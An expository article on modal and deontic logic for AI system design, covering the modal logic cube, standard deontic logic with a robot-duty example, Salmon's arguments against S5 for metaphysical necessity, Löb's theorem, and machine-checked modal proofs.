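# Choosing a modal logic for an AI system: S5, D and the modal logic cube

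## The logics of the cube and what each one assumes

Modal logic studies reasoning with words such as "necessarily", "possibly", "must" and "may". In ordinary propositional logic, which covers "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", the truth of a compound sentence depends only on whether its parts are true. Modal words do not work this way, so no truth table can define them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets" are both true, but "Necessarily, dogs are dogs" is true and "Necessarily, dogs are pets" is false.

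Modal logic in the narrow sense covers necessity and possibility, which logicians call alethic notions because they concern truth. More broadly, it also covers notions such as time, knowledge, belief and duty. Deontic logic is the branch that deals with obligation and permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers had noticed the parallel between necessity and duty by the tenth century. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic an active field with a symbolic system in 1951.

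The parallel between necessity and obligation is limited, because whatever is necessary is the case, but people and machines often fail to do what is obligatory. Anyone building a system to reason about what a machine ought to do must therefore choose which logical laws apply to "ought", and a bad choice lets the system draw false conclusions from true premises. The usual starting point is the modal logic cube, a diagram of fifteen logics that differ in a few axioms.

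### Worlds and arrows

A letter such as p stands for a sentence. ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", and p → q means "if p then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. Modal logic adds □p for "necessarily p" and ◊p for "possibly p". The two operators are interdefinable, with ◊p short for ¬□¬p, because p is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary. Deontic logicians write Op for "it is obligatory that p" and Pp for "it is permitted that p", and they likewise define Pp as ¬O¬p. For example, a robot may wait exactly when it has no duty not to wait. Formally, O is □ under another reading, so every law for □ has a counterpart for O, but that counterpart may be false.

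To give the operators a meaning, logicians use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, although the term is grander than much of its use. Worlds can be situations, stages of a process, states of information or simply points in a graph, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains. The idea that necessity is truth in all possible worlds goes back to Leibniz. In the 1950s Stig Kanger, Jaakko Hintikka, Saul Kripke and Richard Montague added the accessibility relation, a set of arrows between worlds. An arrow from w to v means that v counts when someone evaluates a modal sentence at w. The truth clauses are then:

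- □p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world that w accesses.
- ◊p is true at w if and only if p is true at some world that w accesses.
- Op is true at w if and only if p is true at every world that is acceptable from the standpoint of w.
- Pp is true at w if and only if p is true at some world that is acceptable from the standpoint of w.

O and P have the same truth clauses as □ and ◊, with a particular choice of accessibility relation. For necessity, w accesses the worlds that are possible given the facts of w, and for obligation, it accesses the worlds in which everything obligatory at w gets done. If w accesses no world, then □p is true at w for every p, even a contradiction, because there is no accessible world where p is false, and ◊p is false at w for every p.

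Suppose a robot ought to report a fault in its arm but does not. Let p be "the robot reports the fault". In the actual world, w0, p is false. The only world that w0 accesses is w1, where p is true, and w1 accesses only itself. Op is true at w0 because p is true in every world that w0 accesses. So Op ∧ ¬p is true at w0, which means that the robot has breached its duty, and the description contains no contradiction.

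A frame consists of the worlds and arrows of such a model, without the truth values. In *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, which formalises modal logic for the proof assistant Lean, Girlando and Montesi (2026) call a formula valid at a frame when it is true at every world of the frame, whatever truth values the letters have. The laws of a logic are the formulas valid at every frame of a certain kind, so one countermodel is enough to show that a formula is not a law.

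### K and the five axioms

The weakest logic of the cube is K, which takes its name from Kripke. It puts no condition on the arrows. Its laws are the formulas valid at all frames, and two principles on top of propositional logic suffice to derive them:

- Distribution: □(p → q) → (□p → □q). If the robot ought to see to it that a report brings a technician, and it ought to report, then it ought to be that a technician comes.
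- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, then so is □A.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, so we can't infer from the fact that the report is missing that it is necessarily missing. Under the deontic reading, the rule still has the strange result that every logical truth is obligatory. For example, the robot ought either to report or not to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on deontic logic treats this as a convenience that keeps the mathematics simple, and few logicians have defended it as a truth about duty. K also gives Op → O(p ∨ q), where ∨ means "or", so if the robot ought to report the fault, it ought to report the fault or switch itself off. All fifteen logics of the cube contain these results, so a designer who can't accept them needs a logic outside the cube.

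The other fourteen logics come from adding one or more of five axioms to K. Each axiom corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on frames | Read as necessity | Read as obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | □p → ◊p | Serial: every world accesses at least one world | What is necessary is possible | What is obligatory is permitted |
| T | □p → p | Reflexive: every world accesses itself | What is necessary is true | What is obligatory gets done |
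| B | p → □◊p | Symmetric: if w accesses v, then v accesses w | What is true is necessarily possible | What happens ought to be permitted |
| 4 | □p → □□p | Transitive: if w accesses v and v accesses u, then w accesses u | What is necessary is necessarily necessary | What is obligatory ought to be obligatory |
| 5 | ◊p → □◊p | Euclidean: if w accesses v and u, then v accesses u | What is possible is necessarily possible | What is permitted ought to be permitted |

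An axiom is valid on a frame if and only if the frame meets the axiom's condition. For axiom T, the condition is that every world accesses itself. Suppose a frame meets it. If □p is true at w, then p is true at every world that w accesses, including w itself. Now suppose some world w does not access itself. Let p be false at w and true everywhere else. Then □p is true at w but p is false there, so T fails. The proofs for the other axioms follow the same plan, with truth values chosen to make the axiom fail when a required arrow is missing.

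E. J. Lemmon and Dana Scott found the general rule behind these pairs. If ◊ʰ stands for h diamonds in a row and □ⁱ for i boxes in a row, then any axiom of the form ◊ʰ□ⁱp → □ʲ◊ᵏp corresponds to the condition that whenever w reaches v in h steps and u in j steps, v reaches some world x in i steps and u reaches the same x in k steps. All five axioms have this form. For T, i is 1 and the rest are 0, so v, u and x are all w, and w must reach x in one step, which means that w accesses itself. For 5, i is 0 and the rest are 1, which gives the Euclidean condition. A designer who wants another axiom of this form can quickly work out what it assumes about the arrows.

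For necessity, D and T are hardly in dispute, but B is harder to judge. B is p → □◊p, meaning that anything true is necessarily possible. It is equivalent to ◊□p → p, meaning that anything possibly necessary is true, which is far from obvious. B seems plausible because it is easily confused with the weaker □(p → ◊p), which follows from T alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on modal logic traces the confusion to English, where "if p, then necessarily q" can mean either □(p → q) or p → □q.

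Axioms 4 and 5 concern stacked operators. With T and 4, a row of boxes shortens to a single box, so "necessarily necessary" adds nothing to "necessary". With T and 5, a row that mixes boxes and diamonds also shortens to its last operator, so ◊□p is equivalent to □p.

The unreported fault example satisfies axioms D, 4 and 5 but not T or B. D holds on the robot's frame because both worlds access w1. Axiom 4 holds because every two-step route ends at w1, which both worlds also access directly. Axiom 5 holds because w1 is the only world that anything accesses, and it accesses itself. T fails at w0, which does not access itself, because Op is true there and p is false. B fails because w0 accesses w1 but w1 does not access w0. The report is missing at w0, so by B it ought to be permitted that the report is missing. But w1 accesses only itself, and the report is present there, so a missing report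 is not permitted at w1.

### Why 32 combinations give fifteen logics

Five axioms, each in or out, allow 32 combinations. Goré, Heinle and Heuerding (1997), in *Relations between Propositional Normal Modal Logics*, count fifteen distinct logics among them and list which axioms follow from which. The frame conditions make these dependencies easy to see:

- T gives D. A world that accesses itself accesses at least one world.
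- T and 5 give B. If w accesses v, it also accesses itself, and by the Euclidean condition v accesses w.
- T and 5 give 4. Suppose w accesses v and v accesses u. By symmetry v accesses w as well, and so by the Euclidean condition w accesses u.
- With B in place, 4 gives 5 and 5 gives 4.
- D, B and 4 give T. By seriality w accesses some v, by symmetry v accesses w, and by transitivity w accesses w.

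The next table sorts all the combinations by whether they contain T, D without T, or neither.

| Further axioms | Neither D nor T | D without T | T (with or without D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K | D | T |
| B | KB | DB | B |
| 4 | K4 | D4 | S4 |
| 5 | K5 | D5 | S5 |
| 4 and 5 | K45 | D45 | S5 |
| B with 4, with 5 or with both | KB5 | S5 | S5 |

The column without D or T contains six different logics, the D column adds five and the T column adds four, for a total of fifteen. Of the 32 combinations, 13 are equivalent to S5 and three to KB5.

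D, T and B each name both an axiom and the logic that results from it, and the logic B also contains axiom T. Some authors write M for T, and many write KD and KD45 for the logics D and D45. Goré and his co-authors open their paper by calling the literature "notorious" for such overlapping names.

*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025), which describes a library for another proof assistant, places K at one corner of the diagram and S5 at the opposite one. A line between two logics means that one proves everything the other proves and more. Adding conditions leaves fewer frames, so more formulas are valid at all of them. S5 is the strongest of the fifteen logics. Its frames are those whose accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, so the worlds fall into groups, and each world accesses every world in its own group and none outside it.

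The number of routes to S5 struck Garson (2006), in *Relations between the Modal Logics*, who recommends comparing frame conditions as the easy way to prove that they all arrive at the same place. Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana (2015), in *Systematic Verification of the Modal Logic Cube in Isabelle/HOL*, did this by machine. Their starting point is T with 5, and they show seven alternatives to be equivalent to it:

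- T with B and 5
- T with 4 and 5
- T with 4 and B
- T with 4, B and 5
- D with 4 and B
- D with B and 5
- D with 4, B and 5

Three of the seven axiom sets omit T but still imply it, which can catch out anyone formalising duty. Suppose a designer accepts that what is obligatory is permitted (D), that what is obligatory ought to be obligatory (4), and that what happens ought to be permitted (B). Only B looks at all doubtful. Yet together these axioms imply Op → p, which means that duties are always met, even though the designer never explicitly assumed this.

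### Standard deontic logic

The logic D is called standard deontic logic (SDL) when □ is read as "it is obligatory that" and written O. It consists of propositional logic, the distribution axiom and necessitation rule for O, and axiom D, usually written Op → ¬O¬p. Its models are sets of worlds with an acceptability relation. The only condition on this relation is seriality, which means that for every world, at least one world is acceptable from its standpoint. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses the same definition and points out that, as a result, there is always an ideal world, where all the norms hold.

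Axiom D is valid here because Op and O¬p can't both be true at a world w. If they were, p and ¬p would both be true at every world acceptable from w. Seriality guarantees at least one such world, and no world contains a contradiction. In K, which doesn't require seriality, both duties can hold, but only at a world from which no world is acceptable, and there everything is obligatory. Under D, then, the robot can never be obliged both to report and not to report. Some philosophers reject D's assumption that such conflicts of duty are impossible.

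Logicians can also build SDL from a ranking of worlds. Each world has its own ordering of all the worlds from better to worse, and Op is true at a world when p holds in all the best worlds in its ordering. The resulting logic is SDL as long as every ordering has at least one best world. Plain obligations don't need the ranking, but it became useful when logicians turned to duties that hold only under a condition, including contrary-to-duty obligations, which SDL handles badly.

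### Ought duties to be fulfilled, and can they be stacked?

SDL must leave out Op → p because obligations are not always fulfilled. Many deontic logicians still feel that obligations ought to be fulfilled, which is written O(Op → p).

The formula O(Op → p) is not a theorem of SDL. For it to be valid, every world that is acceptable from some world must also be acceptable from itself. The robot's model meets this condition because w1 accesses itself, so O(Op → p) is true at w0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives a countermodel with three worlds in a chain, which also fits the robot example. Suppose w0 accesses only w1, w1 accesses only w2, and w2 accesses only itself, and the robot reports at w2 but not at w1. At w1 the robot fails in its duty to report, yet w1 is acceptable by the standards of w0. So O(Op → p) is false at w0, although every world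 accesses something and all the laws of SDL hold.

Adopting axiom 5 also makes O(Op → p) a theorem. The Euclidean condition requires that if a world w accesses v and u, then v accesses u. Since v and u can be the same world, any world that w accesses must access itself.

The same chain of worlds bears on an older disagreement about whether OOp means anything more than Op. At w0, OOp is true because Op is true at w1, but Op is false because the report is missing at w1. One can read w0 as a workplace where robots have no duty to report faults but ought to have one. The missing report at w1 breaks a rule that holds at w1 but not at w0.

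On one view of obligation, that distinction is worth keeping because OOp calls for adopting a duty that may not yet be in force. On the rival view, "it ought to be that it ought to be" merely repeats itself, and logicians who hold this view add axioms that make OOp equivalent to Op. Some logicians have excluded nested operators from the language altogether. In von Wright's 1951 system, O applied to names of types of action, such as "attending". It could not apply again to "attending is obligatory", which is a sentence rather than the name of an action. Bengt Hansson later excluded nesting too, and commented that almost all the philosophical problems of deontic logic could still be expressed without it. *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) reports this and lists sentences that a language without nesting cannot express, such as "It is obligatory that it is obligatory that everyone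 keeps his promises."

The principle that duties ought to be fulfilled, O(Op → p), implies OOp → Op by distribution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* explain. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore accept that whatever is obligatorily obligatory is obligatory. Axiom 4 adds the converse, Op → OOp, so that OOp and Op become equivalent. However, a logician can accept OOp → Op and still reject O(Op → p).

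### The robot in S5

Suppose a supervisor program monitors the robot, and its designer has given it S5, a familiar logic of necessity, to reason about duty. The program has one rule, Op, meaning that the robot ought to report the fault. It then reasons as follows.

1. Op, by the rule.
2. Op → p, by axiom T.
3. Therefore p: the robot has reported the fault.

The program has reached this conclusion without checking the log. If it then checks the log and finds no report, it holds both p and ¬p, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

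Axiom T also gives the wrong result for permission. It applies to any sentence, so it gives O¬q → ¬q. The contrapositive is q → ¬O¬q, which is q → Pq, so whatever happens is permitted. If q stands for "the robot did not report", the program infers that the robot was permitted not to report. An auditor that reasoned this way would never find a breach, because a breach has the form Op ∧ ¬p, which is false at every world of every S5 model.

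An S5 frame needs an arrow from w0 to itself, which makes w0 count as acceptable by its own standards. Since the report is missing at w0, Op is no longer true there. In S5, the designer can keep either the duty or the fact that the robot neglected it, but not both.

The fault comes from axiom T, so the logics T, B and S4 share it. S5's rules for stacked operators don't cause it. KD45 keeps those rules but omits T, and the robot's model satisfies all of KD45's axioms. Benzmüller and colleagues use the same frame, with two worlds and two arrows, to separate S5 from KD45.

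Ernst Mally made this mistake in 1926, when he published the first symbolic deontic logic of the twentieth century. In his system, something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. Mally had not set out to show this, but he reluctantly accepted it because it followed from premises that seemed faultless to him.

S5 is often used as the logic of knowledge, where T is right because nobody can know what is false. KD45, which lacks T, is often used as the logic of belief, since beliefs can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls both choices traditional.

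A single system can also contain several operators with different logics. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), the operators for necessity, knowledge and agency ("stit", short for "sees to it that") all obey S5, while the operator for obligations that depend on the agent's beliefs obeys KD45. The operators also interact, so that if an agent has such an obligation, it is possible for the agent to fulfil it knowingly. This is a version of Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".

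### From a reading to a logic

We choose a logic from the cube by fixing what the operator means, deciding which conditions the arrows must meet under that meaning, and reading off the axioms. For example, if the operator means "it will always be the case that", the arrows run from earlier moments to later ones. Earlier-than is transitive, which gives axiom 4, and if time has no last moment, it is serial, which gives D. T fails because something can be true at all future times and false now. B fails because later moments do not precede earlier ones, and 5 fails because it would require any two future moments to precede each other. The table lists the logic with only D and 4 as D4.

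The same expression can require different arrows in different contexts. Someone who says "I have to pay my bills" knows that the bills stay unpaid in some possible worlds. Here the arrows lead only to worlds where the speaker avoids the penalties for not paying, and the actual world may not be among them.

Sometimes the procedure leads to a logic outside the cube. If □p means that a system of arithmetic can prove p, neither T nor D is acceptable, because the system might be unsound or inconsistent. The standard logic for this reading is GL, which has the axiom □(□p → p) → □p. None of the fifteen logics in the cube contains this axiom.

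For the robot, arrows lead to acceptable worlds. At least one course of action should always be acceptable, so the relation is serial and D holds. The world where the robot keeps quiet about the fault is not acceptable by that world's own standards, so the relation is not reflexive and T fails. B fails too, because w1 is acceptable from w0 but not the reverse, so the relation is not symmetric. Whether to add 4 and 5 depends on where the robot's duties come from. If one fixed code applies in every world, the same worlds are acceptable from everywhere, so the relation is transitive and Euclidean and the logic is KD45. If the code is open to criticism, and the system has to represent duties that the robot ought to have but does not, the logic must leave out both 5 and O(Op → p), because either one would imply that the robot already has every duty it ought to have.

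## Salmon's table and whether S5 is the logic of necessity

S5 fails for duty because of axiom T, but T is right for necessity, since whatever is necessary is true. Most philosophers have also accepted the rest of S5 for necessity. The main challenge is to axioms 4 and 5, and comes from an argument about a wooden table.

Necessity here means metaphysical necessity. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it could not have been otherwise, whether or not anyone can know it by reasoning alone. Saul Kripke made the notion central to philosophy in *Naming and Necessity* (1972). A standard example is that gold has atomic number 79. Chemists had to discover this, but an element with a different atomic number would not have been gold.

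### The case for S5

Suppose "necessary" means true in all possible worlds, with no arrows to restrict which worlds count. If p is possible, it is true at some world w. Because w counts as possible from every world, p is possible at every world. So whatever is possible is necessarily possible, which is axiom 5. T holds because "all possible worlds" includes the world we are in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that S5 is sound and complete for this notion of necessity, so its theorems are exactly the formulas valid when □ means "in all worlds". *Possibility Semantics* (2024) repeats the result and calls S5 a standard logic for necessity in philosophy. In the S5 frames of the cube, the worlds may fall into several separate groups, but this doesn't change which formulas are valid, because the truth of a formula at a world depends only on that world's own group.

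Alvin Plantinga, David Lewis and Timothy Williamson have all taken S5 to be the logic of metaphysical necessity. Kripke's semantics is neutral on whether they are right, because it allows the accessibility relation to be an equivalence relation or something weaker.

### The argument from the table

Chandler (1976) argued in *Plantinga and the Contingently Possible* that what is possible varies from world to world. Salmon (1989) developed the argument in *The Logic of What Might Have Been* using a table called Woody, which was originally made from some matter m*.

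1. Woody could have come from slightly different matter, but not from entirely different matter.
2. So there is a limit to how different the matter could have been. Choose matter m just beyond the limit, and matter m′ just inside it that overlaps with m as much as possible.
3. Woody could have come from m′.
4. If Woody had come from m′, then m would have been only slightly different from its original matter, and Woody could have come from m.
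5. So it is possibly possible that Woody came from m, but it is not possible.

If p stands for "Woody came from m", then ◊◊p is true and ◊p is false. The table is therefore a counterexample to ◊◊p → ◊p, the form of axiom 4 that Yagisawa (2017) uses in *S4 to 5D*. We get this form from □p → □□p by putting ¬p for p and taking the contrapositive. Both S4 and S5 contain axiom 4.

Chandler's own example, which is easier to draw, is an imaginary object called Alfred with three parts, numbered 1, 2 and 3. By stipulation, Alfred could have begun with other parts, as long as it kept at least two of its original three. One world therefore accesses another when Alfred has at least two of the same parts in both. The last four columns of the table give the number of shared parts.

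| World | Alfred's parts | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| w1 | 4, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| w2 | 4, 5, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| w3 | 1, 5, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The four worlds form a ring in which each accesses itself and its two neighbours but not the world opposite. Let q be "Alfred began with parts 4, 5 and 3", which is true only at w2. Since w1 accesses w2, ◊q is true at w1, and since w0 accesses w1, ◊◊q is true at w0. But w0 does not access w2, so ◊q is false at w0 and axiom 4 fails.

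Axiom 5 fails in the same model. Let r be "Alfred began with parts 4, 2 and 3", which is true only at w1. Then ◊r is true at w0. But w0 also accesses w3, where ◊r is false because w3 does not access w1. So r is possible at w0 but not necessarily possible. T and B still hold, because every world accesses itself and sharing parts is mutual.

A difficulty, which Chandler credits to Robert Stalnaker, is that two worlds can contain the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in which object those parts form. In w2 the object is Alfred, but a different object, Bernard, could have begun in the same place with the same parts, 4, 5 and 3. Salmon accepts such pairs of worlds, but anyone who thinks the arrangement of matter settles which objects exist will reject them.

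### Which premise to give up

The argument has more premises than axiom 4. Bricker (2023), in *The Bounds of Possibility*, a review of the 2021 book of that name by Cian Dorr, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, sets them out for the height of the Great Pyramid:

- Tolerance: the pyramid could have had any height close to its actual one, say within 10 per cent.
- Non-Contingency: if the pyramid is tolerant in this way, it is necessarily so.
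- Iteration: whatever is possibly possible is possible.
- Persistent Closeness: heights that are close are necessarily close.

Together they imply that the pyramid could have been as small as a thimble. Reducing its height of 147 metres by 10 per cent 85 times brings it below two centimetres. Persistent Closeness is hard to dispute, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up one of the other three. Salmon and Chandler give up Iteration, which is axiom 4.

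The puzzle resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Vagueness does affect where Woody's limit lies, but axiom 4 still fails. Salmon chooses m so that Woody's coming from m is only just definitely impossible. It is then true that Woody could not have come from m, but not true that this is necessary, even if vagueness keeps that claim from being false. The inference from □p to □□p therefore still leads from a truth to something that is not true. Axiom 4 also fails for Alfred, whose limit is not vague.

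However, Alfred's rule is a stipulation, so the model shows only that axiom 4 can coherently fail. Salmon thinks this is enough to show that axiom 4 is not a law of logic, because a law of logic should have no coherent counterexamples. On his view, if axiom 4 is true, it is a truth of metaphysics. Defenders of S5 can accept this and still use S5, but they then need an argument for it as a theory of what is possible.

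### Are all the worlds supposed to count?

Lewis objected to Salmon's defence. He argued that anyone who describes a world where Woody comes from m has admitted that there is such a world, and has no good reason to ignore it. In Lewis's words, "Accessible or not, they're still worlds." Restricting the worlds makes sense for physical necessity, which concerns only worlds that obey certain laws, but on Lewis's view metaphysical necessity has no restriction.

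Salmon replies that a world is a complete way for things to be, and that some ways for things to be are impossible, such as one in which Nathan Salmon is a credit card account. If every world counted in deciding what is possible, including the inconsistent ones, everything would be possible and nothing would be necessary. So only worlds that might have been actual can count, and the simple proof of axiom 5 then has a gap. It assumes that a world that is possible as things are would still have been possible if things had been different, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

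The reply defeats the proof but doesn't show that S5 is false. We can still fix one set of worlds and define "possible" as true at some world in the set. If the set includes worlds where Woody comes from m, then Woody could have come from m after all. If it excludes them, then even if Woody had come from m′, it would have been impossible for Woody to come from m. Salmon calls the second choice the "ostrich approach". He shows that it gives the logic of "actually necessary", which obeys S5 even if "necessary" obeys only T.

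Murray and Wilson (2012) explain Salmon's cases differently, by making what is possible depend on which world we treat as actual. If we treat w0 as actual, Alfred's possible worlds are w0, w1 and w3, and nested operators range over the same three, so S5 holds. If we treat w1 as actual, his possible worlds are w0, w1 and w2. This keeps S5 and still allows that w2 would have been possible if w1 had been actual, but ◊◊q no longer expresses that. *Modal perspectivalism* (*Synthese*, 2025) proposes a rival solution in which metaphysical modality itself depends on a perspective.

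In a 1987 letter to Salmon, Kripke wrote that he had seriously considered whether philosophers were justified in treating S5 as the basic modal logic, and that he was "getting closer" to accepting Salmon's solution. Salmon, who now spells his name Salmón, quotes part of the letter in *Alethic modalities* (Salmón 2024).

### Counterparts and coinciding tables

In Lewis's counterpart theory, each thing exists in only one world. "Woody could have come from m′" means that some world contains a table that came from m′ and resembles Woody closely enough to be its counterpart. Resemblance is not transitive, so a counterpart of Woody's counterpart may not be a counterpart of Woody. This explains how it can be possibly possible, but not possible, that Woody came from m.

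Salmón points out that Lewis argued for S5 although his counterpart theory supports neither S5 nor S4. According to Bricker, Lewis could keep Iteration for complete sentences only because his formal language had no names. This explanation does not support axiom 4, because it depends on the axiom failing for sentences about particular things.

Bricker, a counterpart theorist, describes two ways to treat names. If we reselect Woody's counterparts each time we move to another world, axiom 4 fails even though □ ranges over every possible world. If we choose the counterparts once and keep them, axiom 4 holds and Non-Contingency fails. So "true in all worlds" does not by itself guarantee S5 once the language contains names. MacKay (2025), in *Counterpart theory and tolerance*, argues that counterpart theorists should not rely on intransitive relations, and solves the puzzles with transitive relations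 and context-sensitive names.

Dorr, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri reject Non-Contingency without using counterparts. On their view, an object's limits stay the same from world to world, so Alfred must have two of parts 1, 2 and 3 in every world, and even at w1 it could not have begun with 4, 5 and 3. People at w1 who said that their three-part object could have had one different part would still be right, because they would be talking about a different object in the same place. This view keeps axiom 4, but it implies that every table shares its place with countless other objects that differ from it only in what is possible for them, and that none of those others is a table.

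### The broadest necessity

The three philosophers also argue directly for axiom 4. They hold that metaphysical necessity is the broadest necessity, meaning that it has the widest range of possibilities. If axiom 4 failed for it, being necessarily necessary would be a stricter condition than being necessary, and would itself be a broader necessity, which contradicts the claim that metaphysical necessity is the broadest.

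This is a good argument about whatever necessity is the broadest. Salmón accepts a similar one and thinks the logic of the broadest necessity appears to be S5, but he denies that metaphysical necessity is the broadest. For example, Julius Caesar could not have been a number, but supposing that he was breaks no law of logic or mathematics. Logical and mathematical possibility are therefore wider than metaphysical possibility. Salmón believes the logic of metaphysical necessity is T.

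The opposing argument relies on identities between properties. If being gold is the same property as being made of atoms with 79 protons, then "gold things are made of such atoms" states the same proposition as "gold things are gold", which is necessary in the broadest sense. Salmón replies that the properties differ, because gold has another atomic number in some logically possible worlds. His opponents deny that such worlds exist, so this reply alone will not persuade them. Salmón also argues that the corresponding sentences about Woody differ in meaning, since one is trivial and the other informative. Whether metaphysical necessity obeys axiom 4 therefore depends partly on how finely we distinguish properties and propositions.

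In *The Broadest Necessity*, Bacon (2017) studies the question in higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and operators as well as objects. He defines p as broadly necessary when every operator that applies to a tautology also applies to p. He proves that this is the broadest necessity and that it obeys at least S4. Axiom 5 is valid in the "full" models, where the quantifiers range over every function of each type, but Bacon also constructs models in which the logic is exactly S4. He gives tentative reasons to think S5 is too strong, and argues that metaphysical necessity is not the broadest. In *A Theory of Necessities*, Bacon and Zeng (2021) extend this work without assuming a particular view of how finely propositions are distinguished.

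### Axiom B

Alfred's model satisfies axiom B, p → □◊p, so the case against axiom 4 leaves B standing. A short derivation shows why it is equivalent to the less obvious ◊□p → p:

1. p → □◊p, which is axiom B.
2. ¬p → □◊¬p, putting ¬p for p.
3. ¬p → ¬◊□p, because □◊¬p and ¬◊□p are equivalent.
4. ◊□p → p, the contrapositive of step 3.

The last line means that anyone who grants that a necessary being is possible must accept that one exists. Plantinga relied on S5 for an ontological argument of this sort, and Chandler's paper argues against the assumption behind it.

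The scope ambiguity that makes B look obvious is easier to see in a simpler sentence. "If the robot is moving, then necessarily it is moving" is true if "necessarily" covers the whole conditional, □(p → p), and false if it covers only the second half, p → □p. A small model shows the same difference between □(p → ◊p) and B. Suppose w0 accesses itself and w1, while w1 accesses only itself, and p is true only at w0. Then □(p → ◊p) is true at w0. But ◊p is false at w1, so □◊p is false at w0 even though p is true there. *Actual So Possible* identifies this scope mistake in an argument that every contingent truth is necessarily possible.

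B requires that the actual world would still have been possible no matter which possible world had been actual. Salmon suspects that this is so, but he objects that nobody has shown it to be a matter of logic.

### What a designer might mean by "necessary"

| Reading of □p | Axioms it supports |
|---|---|
| Logic alone requires p | Usually S5 |
| p could not have been otherwise, in the broadest sense | S4 at least, with 5 in dispute |
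| p could not have been otherwise, given limits like Woody's | T and perhaps B |
| One fixed set of physical laws requires p | S5, if all the worlds obey those laws |
| Each world's own physical laws require p there | T |
| The system itself can prove p | 4, but neither T nor D |

The choice of modal logic for logical necessity depends on what counts as logic. Salmon allows that logical necessity can obey all of S5, but notes that its logic may be stronger, since for any consistent sentence, it might be a logical truth that the sentence is possible. *The Logic of Logical Necessity* (Bacon and Fine, 2022) investigates J. C. C. McKinsey's proposal that a sentence is necessary when every sentence of the same logical form is true.

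Hale and Leech describe a common view on which physical necessity is what follows from the laws of physics. A simulator with one set of laws can treat all the worlds that obey them as accessible from each other, which gives S5. Salmon shows that B and 4 fail if the laws can vary between worlds. Suppose every law of w is true at w′, but w′ has an extra law that w breaks. Then w′ is accessible from w, but w is not accessible from w′, so B fails. Suppose also that one of w's laws holds at w′ only by accident. Then a world where that law is false is accessible from w′ but not from w, so 4 fails. The hospital robots discussed later use another reading, on which whatever is already settled at the moment of choice is necessary.

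### Why a system cannot adopt T for its own proofs

Suppose □p means that the system itself can prove p, and that the system is consistent, has mechanically checkable proofs and contains basic arithmetic. T, the axiom □p → p, then means that if the system can prove p, p is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if such a system proves □p → p for some sentence p, it also proves p. The system therefore cannot prove every instance of T, because it would then prove every sentence and be inconsistent.

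The proof uses the distribution axiom, the necessitation rule and axiom 4, all of which hold for provability. It also uses a self-referential sentence L, which we can construct in arithmetic so that the system proves that L is equivalent to □L → p. Now suppose that the system proves □p → p. The derivation then goes as follows.

1. L → (□L → p), by the construction of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □p), by necessitation and distribution.
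3. □L → □□L, by axiom 4.
4. □L → □p, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □L → p, from step 4 and the assumption □p → p.
6. L, from step 5 and the construction of L.
7. □L, by necessitation.
8. p, from steps 5 and 7.

If the system adopted T (□p → p) for every sentence, it would prove □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. Adopting D would have the same result, because in any logic that contains K, D is equivalent to the claim that no contradiction is provable, which is T applied to a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

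GL's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, expresses Löb's theorem in modal notation. Adding T to GL makes it inconsistent, because necessitation turns T into □(□p → p), the GL axiom then gives □p, and T gives p, for any p. A designer can still use T in a stronger system for reasoning about a weaker system's proofs. Standard set theory, for example, proves that every theorem of elementary arithmetic is true.

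## Gödel's ontological argument tested in several logics of the cube

Philosophers who disagree about axioms 4 and 5 can still agree on which axioms a particular argument uses, and a theorem prover can help them find out. They enter the premises and the frame conditions of one logic, search for a proof or a countermodel, then repeat the search with different frame conditions. Logicians have done this thoroughly for an argument for the existence of God that Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970.

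### Modal logic inside higher-order logic

The provers in these experiments work in classical higher-order logic, which has no □. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson therefore defined the modal operators inside it, using their truth conditions in possible-worlds semantics. A sentence becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. For example, □p returns true at w if p returns true at every world that w accesses. A sentence is valid if it returns true at every world.

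□ then abbreviates a quantifier over accessible worlds, so the prover needs no special rules for it. Benzmüller (2020), in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists*, works through the example □∀xPx, "necessarily, everything has P", where P takes a thing and a world. Unfolding ∀ gives a function that returns true at w if P(x, w) holds for every x. Unfolding □ as well gives a function that contains only ordinary quantifiers and returns true at w if P(x, v) holds for every x and every world v accessible from w.

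Each frame condition is an axiom about the accessibility relation, so moving from K to KB or S5 changes only these axioms and leaves the argument's premises unchanged.

### Checking the cube by machine

In 2015, Benzmüller and colleagues used this embedding to check the cube in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Higher-order logic can quantify over relations and propositions, so a single statement can express the link between an axiom and its frame condition. Isabelle proved all five of these statements, which allowed the team to compare logics by comparing their frame conditions.

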